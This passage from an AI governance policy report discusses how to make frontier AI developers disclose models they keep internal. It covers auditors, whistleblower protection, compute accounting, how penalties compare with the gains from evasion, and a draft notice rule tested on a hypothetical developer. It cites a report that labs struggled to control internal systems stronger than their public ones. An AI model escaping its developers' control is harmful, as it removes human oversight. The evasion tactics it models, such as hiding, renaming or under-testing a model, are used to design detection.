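A strict cooling-off rule could be hard to apply in such a small field. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement California's SB 53, lists where its contributors went afterwards. One writer is now at Anthropic, another is at the state office that receives developers' reports, and an adviser is at OpenAI.

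The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests that the Defense Department designate federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors for the classified benchmarks under Executive Order 14409. Their operating agreements restrict outside work, so the centres don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. They also have secure facilities and existing defence contracts. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

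This partly answers Representative Gottheimer's objection, reported by MeriTalk, that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The centres have the clearances, but the proposal gives little evidence that they have enough specialists in drawing out a frontier model's best performance. They are also more independent of the developers than of the government, because the NSA, which sets the threshold, belongs to the department that would appoint the centres.

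Two draft bills would have evaluators report to the government or work inside AI companies. Under Anthropic's draft, as described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent risks to it within 72 hours, so a developer couldn't withhold the worst findings. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). These evaluators would have the best chance of noticing a model that nobody had submitted for testing. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

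Otherwise, the best evidence of such a model is in the company's records. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and to see training processes, governance records, and how the company allocates its computing power. Usage records can also cast doubt on a score. If a company reports that its new model is worse than the old one at finding security flaws, but its security engineers have all switched to the new one, officials should ask why, though the engineers may have switched only because it is faster or cheaper.

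Employees can reveal what the records leave out, such as an instruction not to run a test, but a law may protect only some of them, depending on how it defines who is covered. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

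An engineer who trains models, or who uses one to write code, may not be a covered employee under California's SB 53. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies, and the California Legislature's analysis of the bill confirms that they removed contractors. "Illusion" goes too far for employees, because SB 53 preserves the state's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reasonably believes that a company has broken the law. An engineer on staff who reported an illegally hidden model would therefore have some protection, but a contractor who tested the model and reported it might not. A disclosure rule should explicitly protect contractors and everyone else who trains, tests or uses the models.

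A senior officer who signs a statement about a model can't later claim ignorance, and so will want written assurances from staff. The signature shows nothing about the model itself. An early version of California's vetoed SB 1047, in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have required many developers to certify their compliance every year under penalty of perjury, in a statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. SB 53 has a milder rule against materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Lawmakers added that exemption during the bill's passage, according to the California State Assembly's committee analysis.

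That exception is fair to a developer that made an honest mistake, but it could also protect one that tested a model badly and reported the result accurately. An officer should therefore certify that the list includes every model staff have used, that the developer has not left out any higher score, and that both models were tested with the same tools and budget.

When a developer launches a model, its incentive to report low scores reverses, because customers want high ones. Officials can then compare the launch figures with the earlier report. Suppose the developer reported 79 in March and advertises 88 on a similar test in June. It may have improved the model since March. To find out, officials could retest the March version, if the developer had been required to keep it, with its hash on file. A score of 87 would be strong evidence that the March report was wrong. This check comes too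 late to help defenders prepare, but a developer that expects it has a reason to report accurately.

### What officials can't verify without a release

When a company keeps a model internal, there are no launch scores to check, and no customers or outside researchers are using the model and noticing what it can do. Even officials who have tested every model they know about can't easily show that the company has no better one.

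Officials can partly check a developer's figures by accounting for its computing power. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips running for 30 days, which makes 72 million chip-hours. It attributes 40 million to declared training runs, 20 million to customers and 7 million to staff use, leaving 5 million unexplained. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the unexplained hours amount to about 7 × 10^24 operations. That is far too little to train a frontier model from scratch, but it could be enough to distil one. Idle chips and failed runs could also explain a gap of 7%. Officials would have to trust the logs or get figures from the company that runs the data centre.

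Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit can give. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors can rule out materially significant deception only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues concede that neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. For now, an auditor can report finding no hidden model but can't certify that none exists.

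### What evasion costs and what it saves

Because detection will be uncertain, the gain from evasion matters as much as the checks do. If a developer cared only about money, it would evade the duty when

chance of detection × penalty < cost of disclosing

SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. From January 2027, the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), the penalty clause of the RAISE Act, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Neither law requires a developer to report that a new model has beaten its old one, so the following table assumes that a new rule copies their penalties. It also assumes that a notice costs $20,000 in staff time, that testing costs $312,000, as calculated earlier for six rounds on two models, and that a release delay costs $2 million a day in lost sales.

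| What disclosure involves | Assumed cost | Chance of detection needed at $1 million | Chance needed at $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short notice | $20,000 | 2% | 0.7% |
| Six rounds of testing | $312,000 | 31% | 10% |
| 30-day release delay | $60 million | no chance is high enough | no chance is high enough |

Even if a developer were certain to be caught, the penalties wouldn't deter it from avoiding the delay. The $60 million figure is probably too high, since some customers would wait, but even a tenth of it would be twice the larger penalty.

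The maximum penalties may also overstate what a developer would pay, because both laws scale the amount to the severity of the violation. The total also depends heavily on how courts count violations. If a developer left a model off 12 monthly reports and each counted separately, the maximum would be $12 million at California's rate and $34 million at New York's. New York's separate penalty for failing to file a company disclosure statement is only $1,000 a day, according to Public.law, or $365,000 a year. California's maximum was originally $10 million. At that level, a 3% chance of detection would have made the testing in the table worth paying for.

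A developer's largest expected cost from disclosing may be the government's response. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, reports that the June export controls shut down Anthropic's models for 19 days. Suppose a developer sees a 5% chance that a notice will lead to a similar shutdown of a product that earns $2 million a day. The expected loss is $1.9 million, which brings the cost of a $20,000 notice to $1.92 million. Evasion would then cost less than disclosing at any detection rate if the penalty were $1 million, and at any rate below 64% if it were $3 million. Legislators could reduce the fear of a shutdown by providing that a notice can't by itself justify a restriction, though the government would still have to be able to act on a model that proved dangerous.

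These calculations leave out a developer's reputation, its government contracts and most employees' reluctance to break the law, all of which make disclosure more likely. Nobody has evidence of how often officials would detect a hidden model. A drafter can still strengthen the incentive to disclose by making the penalty grow with time. At $100,000 a day, the penalty for hiding a model for 61 days would be $6.1 million. A growing penalty could also discourage a developer from confessing late, so the rule should offer a large discount to one that comes forward before officials find the model.

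### Why the first notice should be short and confidential

Raising penalties and improving detection are both difficult, and it is easier to make disclosure cheap. A notice could be limited to:

- the developer, the model's hash and its model family
- the date a checkpoint reached the bar or staff first used the model
- its scores on the practice tasks, with the test conditions and the reference model's scores
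- what staff use the model for, and roughly how many have access
- a contact person with a security clearance

The disclosure would leave out the weights, the training data and the method. It should include a line on how the model is used, because a model that helps to build its successors may matter most to the government. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, that would have firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

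A confidential notice, unlike a public report, reveals little to competitors about a coming product, so a company gains less by avoiding it. If the notice requires no approval, the company also avoids the cost of delay, which can be large. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* reports that earlier drafts of the order gave the government access for 90 days before release, not 30. At $2 million a day, a 90-day wait would have cost the developer in the example $180 million.

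The America First Policy Institute would send reports to three agencies. Sending the notice to one office, which could pass details to the others when they need them, would be safer. California's emergency services office must limit reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. New York has a similar exemption, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, but its office can share the reports with other government bodies at its discretion. Sharing helps agencies coordinate, but each new recipient increases the risk of a leak.

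Confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to catch mistakes or favouritism. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the current order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives Congress's audit office no role. An annual count of notices, late reports and penalties would reveal little about any one product, but with so few developers, even the totals might need to be published after a delay.

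A developer can decline to take part in a voluntary scheme without legal penalty, so even a $20,000 notice costs more than staying out. De Mooy qualifies this, arguing that the current arrangements work through government pressure and that laboratories probably calculate that resisting would leave them worse off than complying. The title of Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) goes further and calls the system "de facto" licensing. But officials can only apply pressure over something they know about, and a product launch gives them an obvious occasion. Informal pressure is therefore weakest on models that companies keep to themselves, where the disclosure gap is widest.

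### Objections to compulsory disclosure

A collection of notices would be an attractive target for spies. Leaving out weights and methods limits the damage, because a thief couldn't rebuild a model from the notices. But the thief would still learn which company had the strongest unreleased model, and therefore which one to break into next. The government has to weigh that risk against the chance that a foreign state learns about such a model before American defenders do. Storing each company's notices separately, on classified systems, would help.

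Companies will also object that a notice exposes trade secrets. SB 53 lets them redact secrets from the documents they publish, as long as they describe and justify the redaction and keep the full version for five years. A confidential notice needs fewer redactions, but some combinations of facts are still sensitive. For example, a high score next to an exact figure for training compute could reveal a breakthrough in efficiency. The notice could give the compute as a range, and officials could inspect the exact figure at the company's offices if needed.

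The constitutional objection is that the government may not force a company to speak. Perault argues this in *AI Model Facts* on behalf of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI start-ups and so has an interest in light disclosure duties. He explains that compelled commercial disclosure is usually lawful if it is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. He cites two federal appeals court decisions against California laws. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court objected to making companies give their opinion on risks to children and, by his account, held that the First Amendment limits compelled disclosure even when only the government sees the result. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that social media companies report on their content moderation policies.

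Confidentiality alone therefore wouldn't settle the legal question. But a test score and a date are much closer to plain facts than an opinion about risks to children, and neither case concerned a security agency's need to know about a hacking tool. Perault himself accepts that a law could conceivably require developers to publish results on objective, well-established benchmarks. A secret benchmark is neither well established nor easy for a company to check, which is another reason to base the notice on a published practice set. A disclosure law is riskier where it requires a developer to predict harm or decide whether its model is dangerous, so a drafter can avoid most of the problem by asking the company for facts and leaving the conclusions to officials.

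Perault also argues that disclosure duties fall hardest on start-ups, which may not have a general counsel, while large companies can spread the cost over big legal teams. That is a good argument for an absolute floor and a short form, but it applies less to a company that can afford to train a model above the floor. Some others who favour light regulation are less suspicious of disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point. The burden of reporting the same thing to several governments is easier to avoid. California and New York can both accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule for reports of serious incidents, and legislators could extend that arrangement to notices about models.

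The hardest objection to answer is that a duty based on test results discourages testing. A duty to test sets a minimum, but a company's safety team may want to go well beyond it, with better tools, longer attempts or new kinds of task. If every surprisingly high result led to an investigation of why the earlier score was lower, managers would have a reason to discourage that work. But exempting extra tests entirely would let a developer label its most revealing tests as extra.

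One compromise is to have any result that reaches the threshold trigger the duty to notify, however the developer obtained it. A developer that reports the result promptly would not be penalized for its earlier, lower figure unless it had known that figure was misleading. A developer that finds an unexpected ability in its own model would then lose little by looking further, and the government would get the more accurate score. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for outside auditors and researchers, whose legal protection would depend on following established good practice.

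## A draft rule tried on one developer's year

The short draft rule below combines the design choices discussed so far. It is this report's own illustration, and no government or advocacy group has proposed it. Its numbers suit a test of 1,000 tasks. The 4-point tolerance is the 3.6 points calculated earlier, rounded up, and the 5-point margin comes from the examples on reference models.

1. **Record.** For each test, a developer's record is the highest score it has submitted in a full report.
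2. **Notice.** If a system's score on any test is no more than 4 points below the record, or is higher, the developer sends the agency a brief notice within three days.
3. **Full report.** If the score on any test is at least 5 points above the record, the developer also sends a full report within 30 days.
4. **Names and plans.** The system's name, its stage of development and the developer's plans for it make no difference.
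5. **Testing.** The developer tests a system before staff or other systems start using it, whenever its training compute has grown by half since the last test, and every three months while it is in use. It turns the safeguards off and gives the record-holding model the same tasks, tools and budget. If the developer misses a test, it owes a full report on the system.
6. **Quarterly list.** Every three months, the developer lists all systems that staff or other systems have used since the last list, with their scores.
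7. **Floor.** No duty applies to a system that scores below 40 on every test. A developer with no record owes a full report on its first system that scores 40 or more on any test.

Only a full report changes the record. If a notice also changed it, a developer with a record of 66 could build models that scored 70, 74 and 78 without ever having to file a full report.

### The developer's year

A hypothetical developer scores its models on a general benchmark of 1,000 tasks and a separate cyber test of 1,000 tasks. The agency has a full report on the developer's best model from the previous year, which scored 52 overall and 50 on cyber. The table shows the systems the developer builds this year and the scores at which the draft rule requires a notice or a full report.

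| Month | System | Overall | Cyber | Notice from (overall / cyber) | Full report from (overall / cyber) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | A, released | 60 | 55 | 48 / 46 | 57 / 55 |
| March | B, in staff use | 66 | 62 | 56 / 51 | 65 / 60 |
| April | C, a renamed and slightly retrained B | 65 | 61 | 62 / 58 | 71 / 67 |
| June | D, declared research-only | 72 | 70 | 62 / 58 | 71 / 67 |
| July | D with a filter, on sale | 61 | 12 | 68 / 66 | 77 / 75 |
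| September | E, in staff use | 71 | 80 | 68 / 66 | 77 / 75 |
| November | F, distilled from D, released | 70 | 69 | 68 / 76 | 77 / 85 |

The July product has the same weights as D, so it scores 72 and 70 with the filter off. A model like D, stronger than anything on sale, is plausible. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies were struggling to control internal systems more powerful than their public ones.

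### What the government would learn under four rules

The first rule requires a report when the developer releases a model. The second covers only models on an official list. In its favor, we assume the developer had announced A and B in advance, so officials listed both in January. The third is the America First Policy Institute's test, applied literally to the overall score, and the fourth is the draft rule.

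| System | Release only | Named models | At or above the company's best | Draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January | January | January | full report, January |
| B | never | March | March | full report, March |
| C | never | never | never | notice, April |
| D | never | never | June | full report, June |
| D with a filter | July, as a model that scores 61 | never | never | notice, July |
| E | never | never | never | full report, September |
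| F | November | never | never | notice, November |

In early October, the highest cyber score in the government's files would be 55 under the release rule, 62 under the list, 70 under the literal rule and 80 under the draft. The case is built around known weaknesses of the other rules, so the draft's result doesn't show that it would do as well with a real developer.

The literal rule applies to B and D because both beat everything the company already had. It applies to D even though the developer says D is only for research. This is an advantage over the release rule, under which officials would see a model scoring 61 in July and might conclude that the company had barely improved since January.

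The literal rule misses C by one point. The harm is small if officials only want to know what exists, since they already have a report on B. It would be greater if they had restricted B by name, because staff could switch to C. Under the draft, C is well within the 4-point tolerance, so officials get a notice that places it in B's model family.

E is the most serious omission, because a security agency would want to know about it more than any other model in the table. It scores 71 overall, one point below D, but its cyber score is 10 points higher than D's. The draft requires a full report because E beats the cyber record by more than 5 points. The institute's current benchmarks would cover only cyber skills, though, and on the cyber score alone its rule would catch E. It would still miss C by one point and F by 11.

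F has new weights, so officials couldn't identify it as a version of D by comparing files. It falls two points short of the bar as written, but its release gives the public a model almost as capable as D. The draft requires only a notice, because the government already knows about a stronger model. Officials still learn that this level of ability is now available outside the company.

A release rule like California's could also miss F. If D took 3 × 10^26 operations and distillation cut that by a factor of ten, F would take 3 × 10^25, below SB 53's threshold of 10^26. The law counts later fine-tuning of an existing model towards the total, but AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) does not mention adding the compute used to train a separate model that supplied the training answers. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), comments from a legal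 research institute, lists distillation among developments that could make fixed compute thresholds obsolete.

The release column also overstates what a report contains. SB 53 requires a public report with the release date, supported languages, intended uses and similar facts. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and the results, but the law doesn't require a benchmark score.

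### False alarms and missed reports

Chance can move a system across any of these thresholds. When two models attempt the same 1,000 tasks once, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1.5 points. An exact copy of the record-holding model would gain 5 points by luck in fewer than one in 1,000 tests, so unnecessary full reports should be rare. On a cyber test of only 200 tasks, the copy would gain 5 points about 7% of the time, and both the tolerance and the margin would have to be larger.

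Unnecessary notices would be more common, though each would require only one short form. A system that is really 6 points worse than the record has about a 9% chance of scoring within 4 points of it on one test. If the system is equally weak on several tests with independent errors, the chance that at least one requires a notice is about 17% with two tests and 38% with five.

The opposite mistake, missing a real gain, matters more. B's true overall gain over A is 6 points, just one above the 5-point margin, so the overall test has about a 25% chance of showing a gain below the margin. On the cyber test, where the true gain is 7 points, the chance is about 9%. B would avoid a full report only if it fell short on both tests, which would happen about 2% of the time, and even then the developer would owe a notice.

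### Too many notices

This developer sends 15 documents in a year: seven notices, four full reports and four quarterly lists. The notices cost $140,000 at the $20,000 each assumed earlier. Five such developers would send the agency 75 documents, which a small office could read.

A real company would probably produce many more versions. If 30 teams each fine-tuned D for their own work, the draft would require 30 notices about what is essentially one model. Every checkpoint that came within 4 points of the record would also need a notice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns, in its discussion of incident reporting, that in other fields overly broad criteria have sometimes buried the important reports. It also cites an estimate that handling mandatory cyber-incident reports will cost the US cyber-security agency CISA billions of dollars over ten years, though that scheme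 covers far more organisations.

The simplest correction is to require one notice per model family and put later versions in the quarterly list. A later version would need its own notice only if the developer gave outsiders access to it, and its own full report only if it met the threshold for one. Officials would then learn about C at the end of June instead of in April. That delay is acceptable for a near-copy of a model they already know about, and the remaining notices would be more informative.

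### A disputed benchmark

Suppose the developer objects to E's cyber score of 80 because 60 of the 1,000 tasks had a fault that let a model find the answer. E solved all 60 and D solved 30 of them. Without those tasks, E has 740 out of 940, or 78.7%, and D has 670 out of 940, or 71.3%. The gain falls from 10 points to 7.4, which still requires a full report.

A larger fault could reverse the result. If there were 100 faulty tasks and E solved all of them while D solved none, both models would score 700 out of 900 on the rest, and the apparent improvement would disappear. However, finding the answers that way might itself be a cyber skill.

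The California report predicts that implementation will stall when people disagree about how to measure something. A developer could exploit this by disputing every unwelcome result. The draft should therefore require the developer to file its report using the original score and dispute the score afterwards, as the EU does when a developer contests its classification. If the objection succeeds, the agency corrects both models' scores and the record. The developer will have prepared an unnecessary report, but it won't have had to stop using the model.

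### A developer that stops testing

If the developer never tests E, clause 5 requires a full report anyway, so the developer gains nothing by waiting. A cautious company might file without testing. The agency should then run the test itself. Otherwise, the report will contain no score and the record can't change.

Testing E badly is more tempting. To avoid the full report, the developer needs a cyber score of 74 instead of 80. To avoid the notice as well, it would have to lower the cyber score by at least 15 points, to 65 or less, and the overall score by at least 4, to 67 or less. The lower threshold for a notice therefore makes it much harder to hide E altogether.

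An outside tester would help, but only if it is free to displease the developer. A METR employee told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended that companies be required to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters adds that the state would license auditors and consider assigning them to companies itself.

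These recommendations are not law, but if legislators adopted them, a developer couldn't stop the testing of a known model just by closing its own testing team. An auditor would still need to find E, and a developer willing to leave it off the quarterly list might also hide it from the auditor. The penalties discussed earlier matter most in that case.

### A new company with no record

A new company has no model to compare with, so clause 7 uses the floor. This also prevents a developer from escaping its record by moving a team into a new firm. If D belonged to a firm with no record, the firm would have to give a full report as soon as D scored 40, a much lower threshold than the parent company faced.

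The burden falls on companies that are catching up. If a start-up's models score 41, 47, 53, 59, 65 and 71, it must file six full reports, although none of its models is as good as D. A leader that improves from 72 to 76 must file only a notice.

Raising the floor to 60 would cut the start-up's full reports to two, for the models that score 65 and 71. But any fixed floor would soon become outdated. SB 53's findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may eventually pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation. The floor suggested earlier, which rises with the scores of year-old public models, would keep the number of reports manageable but wouldn't guarantee that models below it were safe.

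### California's criteria

The definitions in SB 53 that California's Department of Technology must review by 1 January 2027 are those of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. In a copy from August 2026, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* listed no filed report. The department can only advise, so the Legislature would have to change the definitions. According to the California Department of Technology, it must take five things into account:

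- similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and in particular any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes
- input from academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies
- how far people can tell, before they begin to train or deploy a model, whether the law will cover them
- how complex it is to work out who or what is covered
- whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer

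The criteria are meant for definitions of who is covered, but the last three are just as useful for judging when a report is due:

| Rule | When a developer can tell | What it has to work out | Who else can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release only | when it plans a release | whether outside access counts as a release | anyone, after a public launch |
| Named models | when officials publish the list | whether the model's name is on it | anyone who knows the name |
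| At or above the company's best | after a test | one comparison | officials who can inspect all the company's models |
| Draft | after a test | two comparisons for each test | officials, for any model they know about |

**Early determination** is the draft's weakest point, because a developer can't know a model's score before the model exists. It does know the thresholds in advance. After June, for example, it knows that its next full report is due when a model scores 77 overall or 75 on cyber. That is enough warning to prepare a report, but if a duty applied during training, such as rules on how to handle the data, the developer would learn too late whether the model was covered.

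The draft also does poorly on **simplicity**. Each test requires only one subtraction and two comparisons, but the developer also has to keep old models for retesting and hold the test conditions constant. With five tests, it would have ten bars to watch. The named list is far simpler, but it misses five of the seven systems in the example. Using only a few tests would simplify the draft, provided that they cover the skills the government fears most.

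The draft does better on **external verifiability**. The agency has the record on file, and officials can repeat a test if the developer has kept the model. The California report notes that outsiders can reproduce test results, whereas checking training compute may require monitoring a company's computers. But nobody can repeat a test on a model they don't know exists. The report also cites a New York AI rule that let companies decide whether it applied to them. The result was widespread "null compliance", in which companies publish nothing and outsiders can't tell whether they are exempt or breaking the rule.

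The quarterly list prevents this for a developer that already has a record, because a missing list is obvious. It doesn't help with a new company that has never filed, which looks the same whether its models score 39 or 79.

**Alignment** with other rules is difficult because, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found, US states and other countries still disagree on key definitions and scope. Ziosi and colleagues note, however, that New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to California's. Another obstacle is that the federal threshold for covered models is secret. As for **stakeholder input**, the department collected comments through an online form until June 2026, but the draft rule has received none. A published practice set would at least give companies and researchers something specific to criticise.

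Also requiring a quarterly list, even an empty one, from any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would help with three of the criteria. This compute limit comes from California's existing definition, and a company can tell before training whether it will exceed it. Officials could also check compute use against data-centre records, so a new company's silence would no longer be ambiguous. A developer that stayed below the limit, perhaps by distilling someone else's model, could still go unnoticed. It would owe a report once its model reached the floor, but officials would have to find out about the model some other way.
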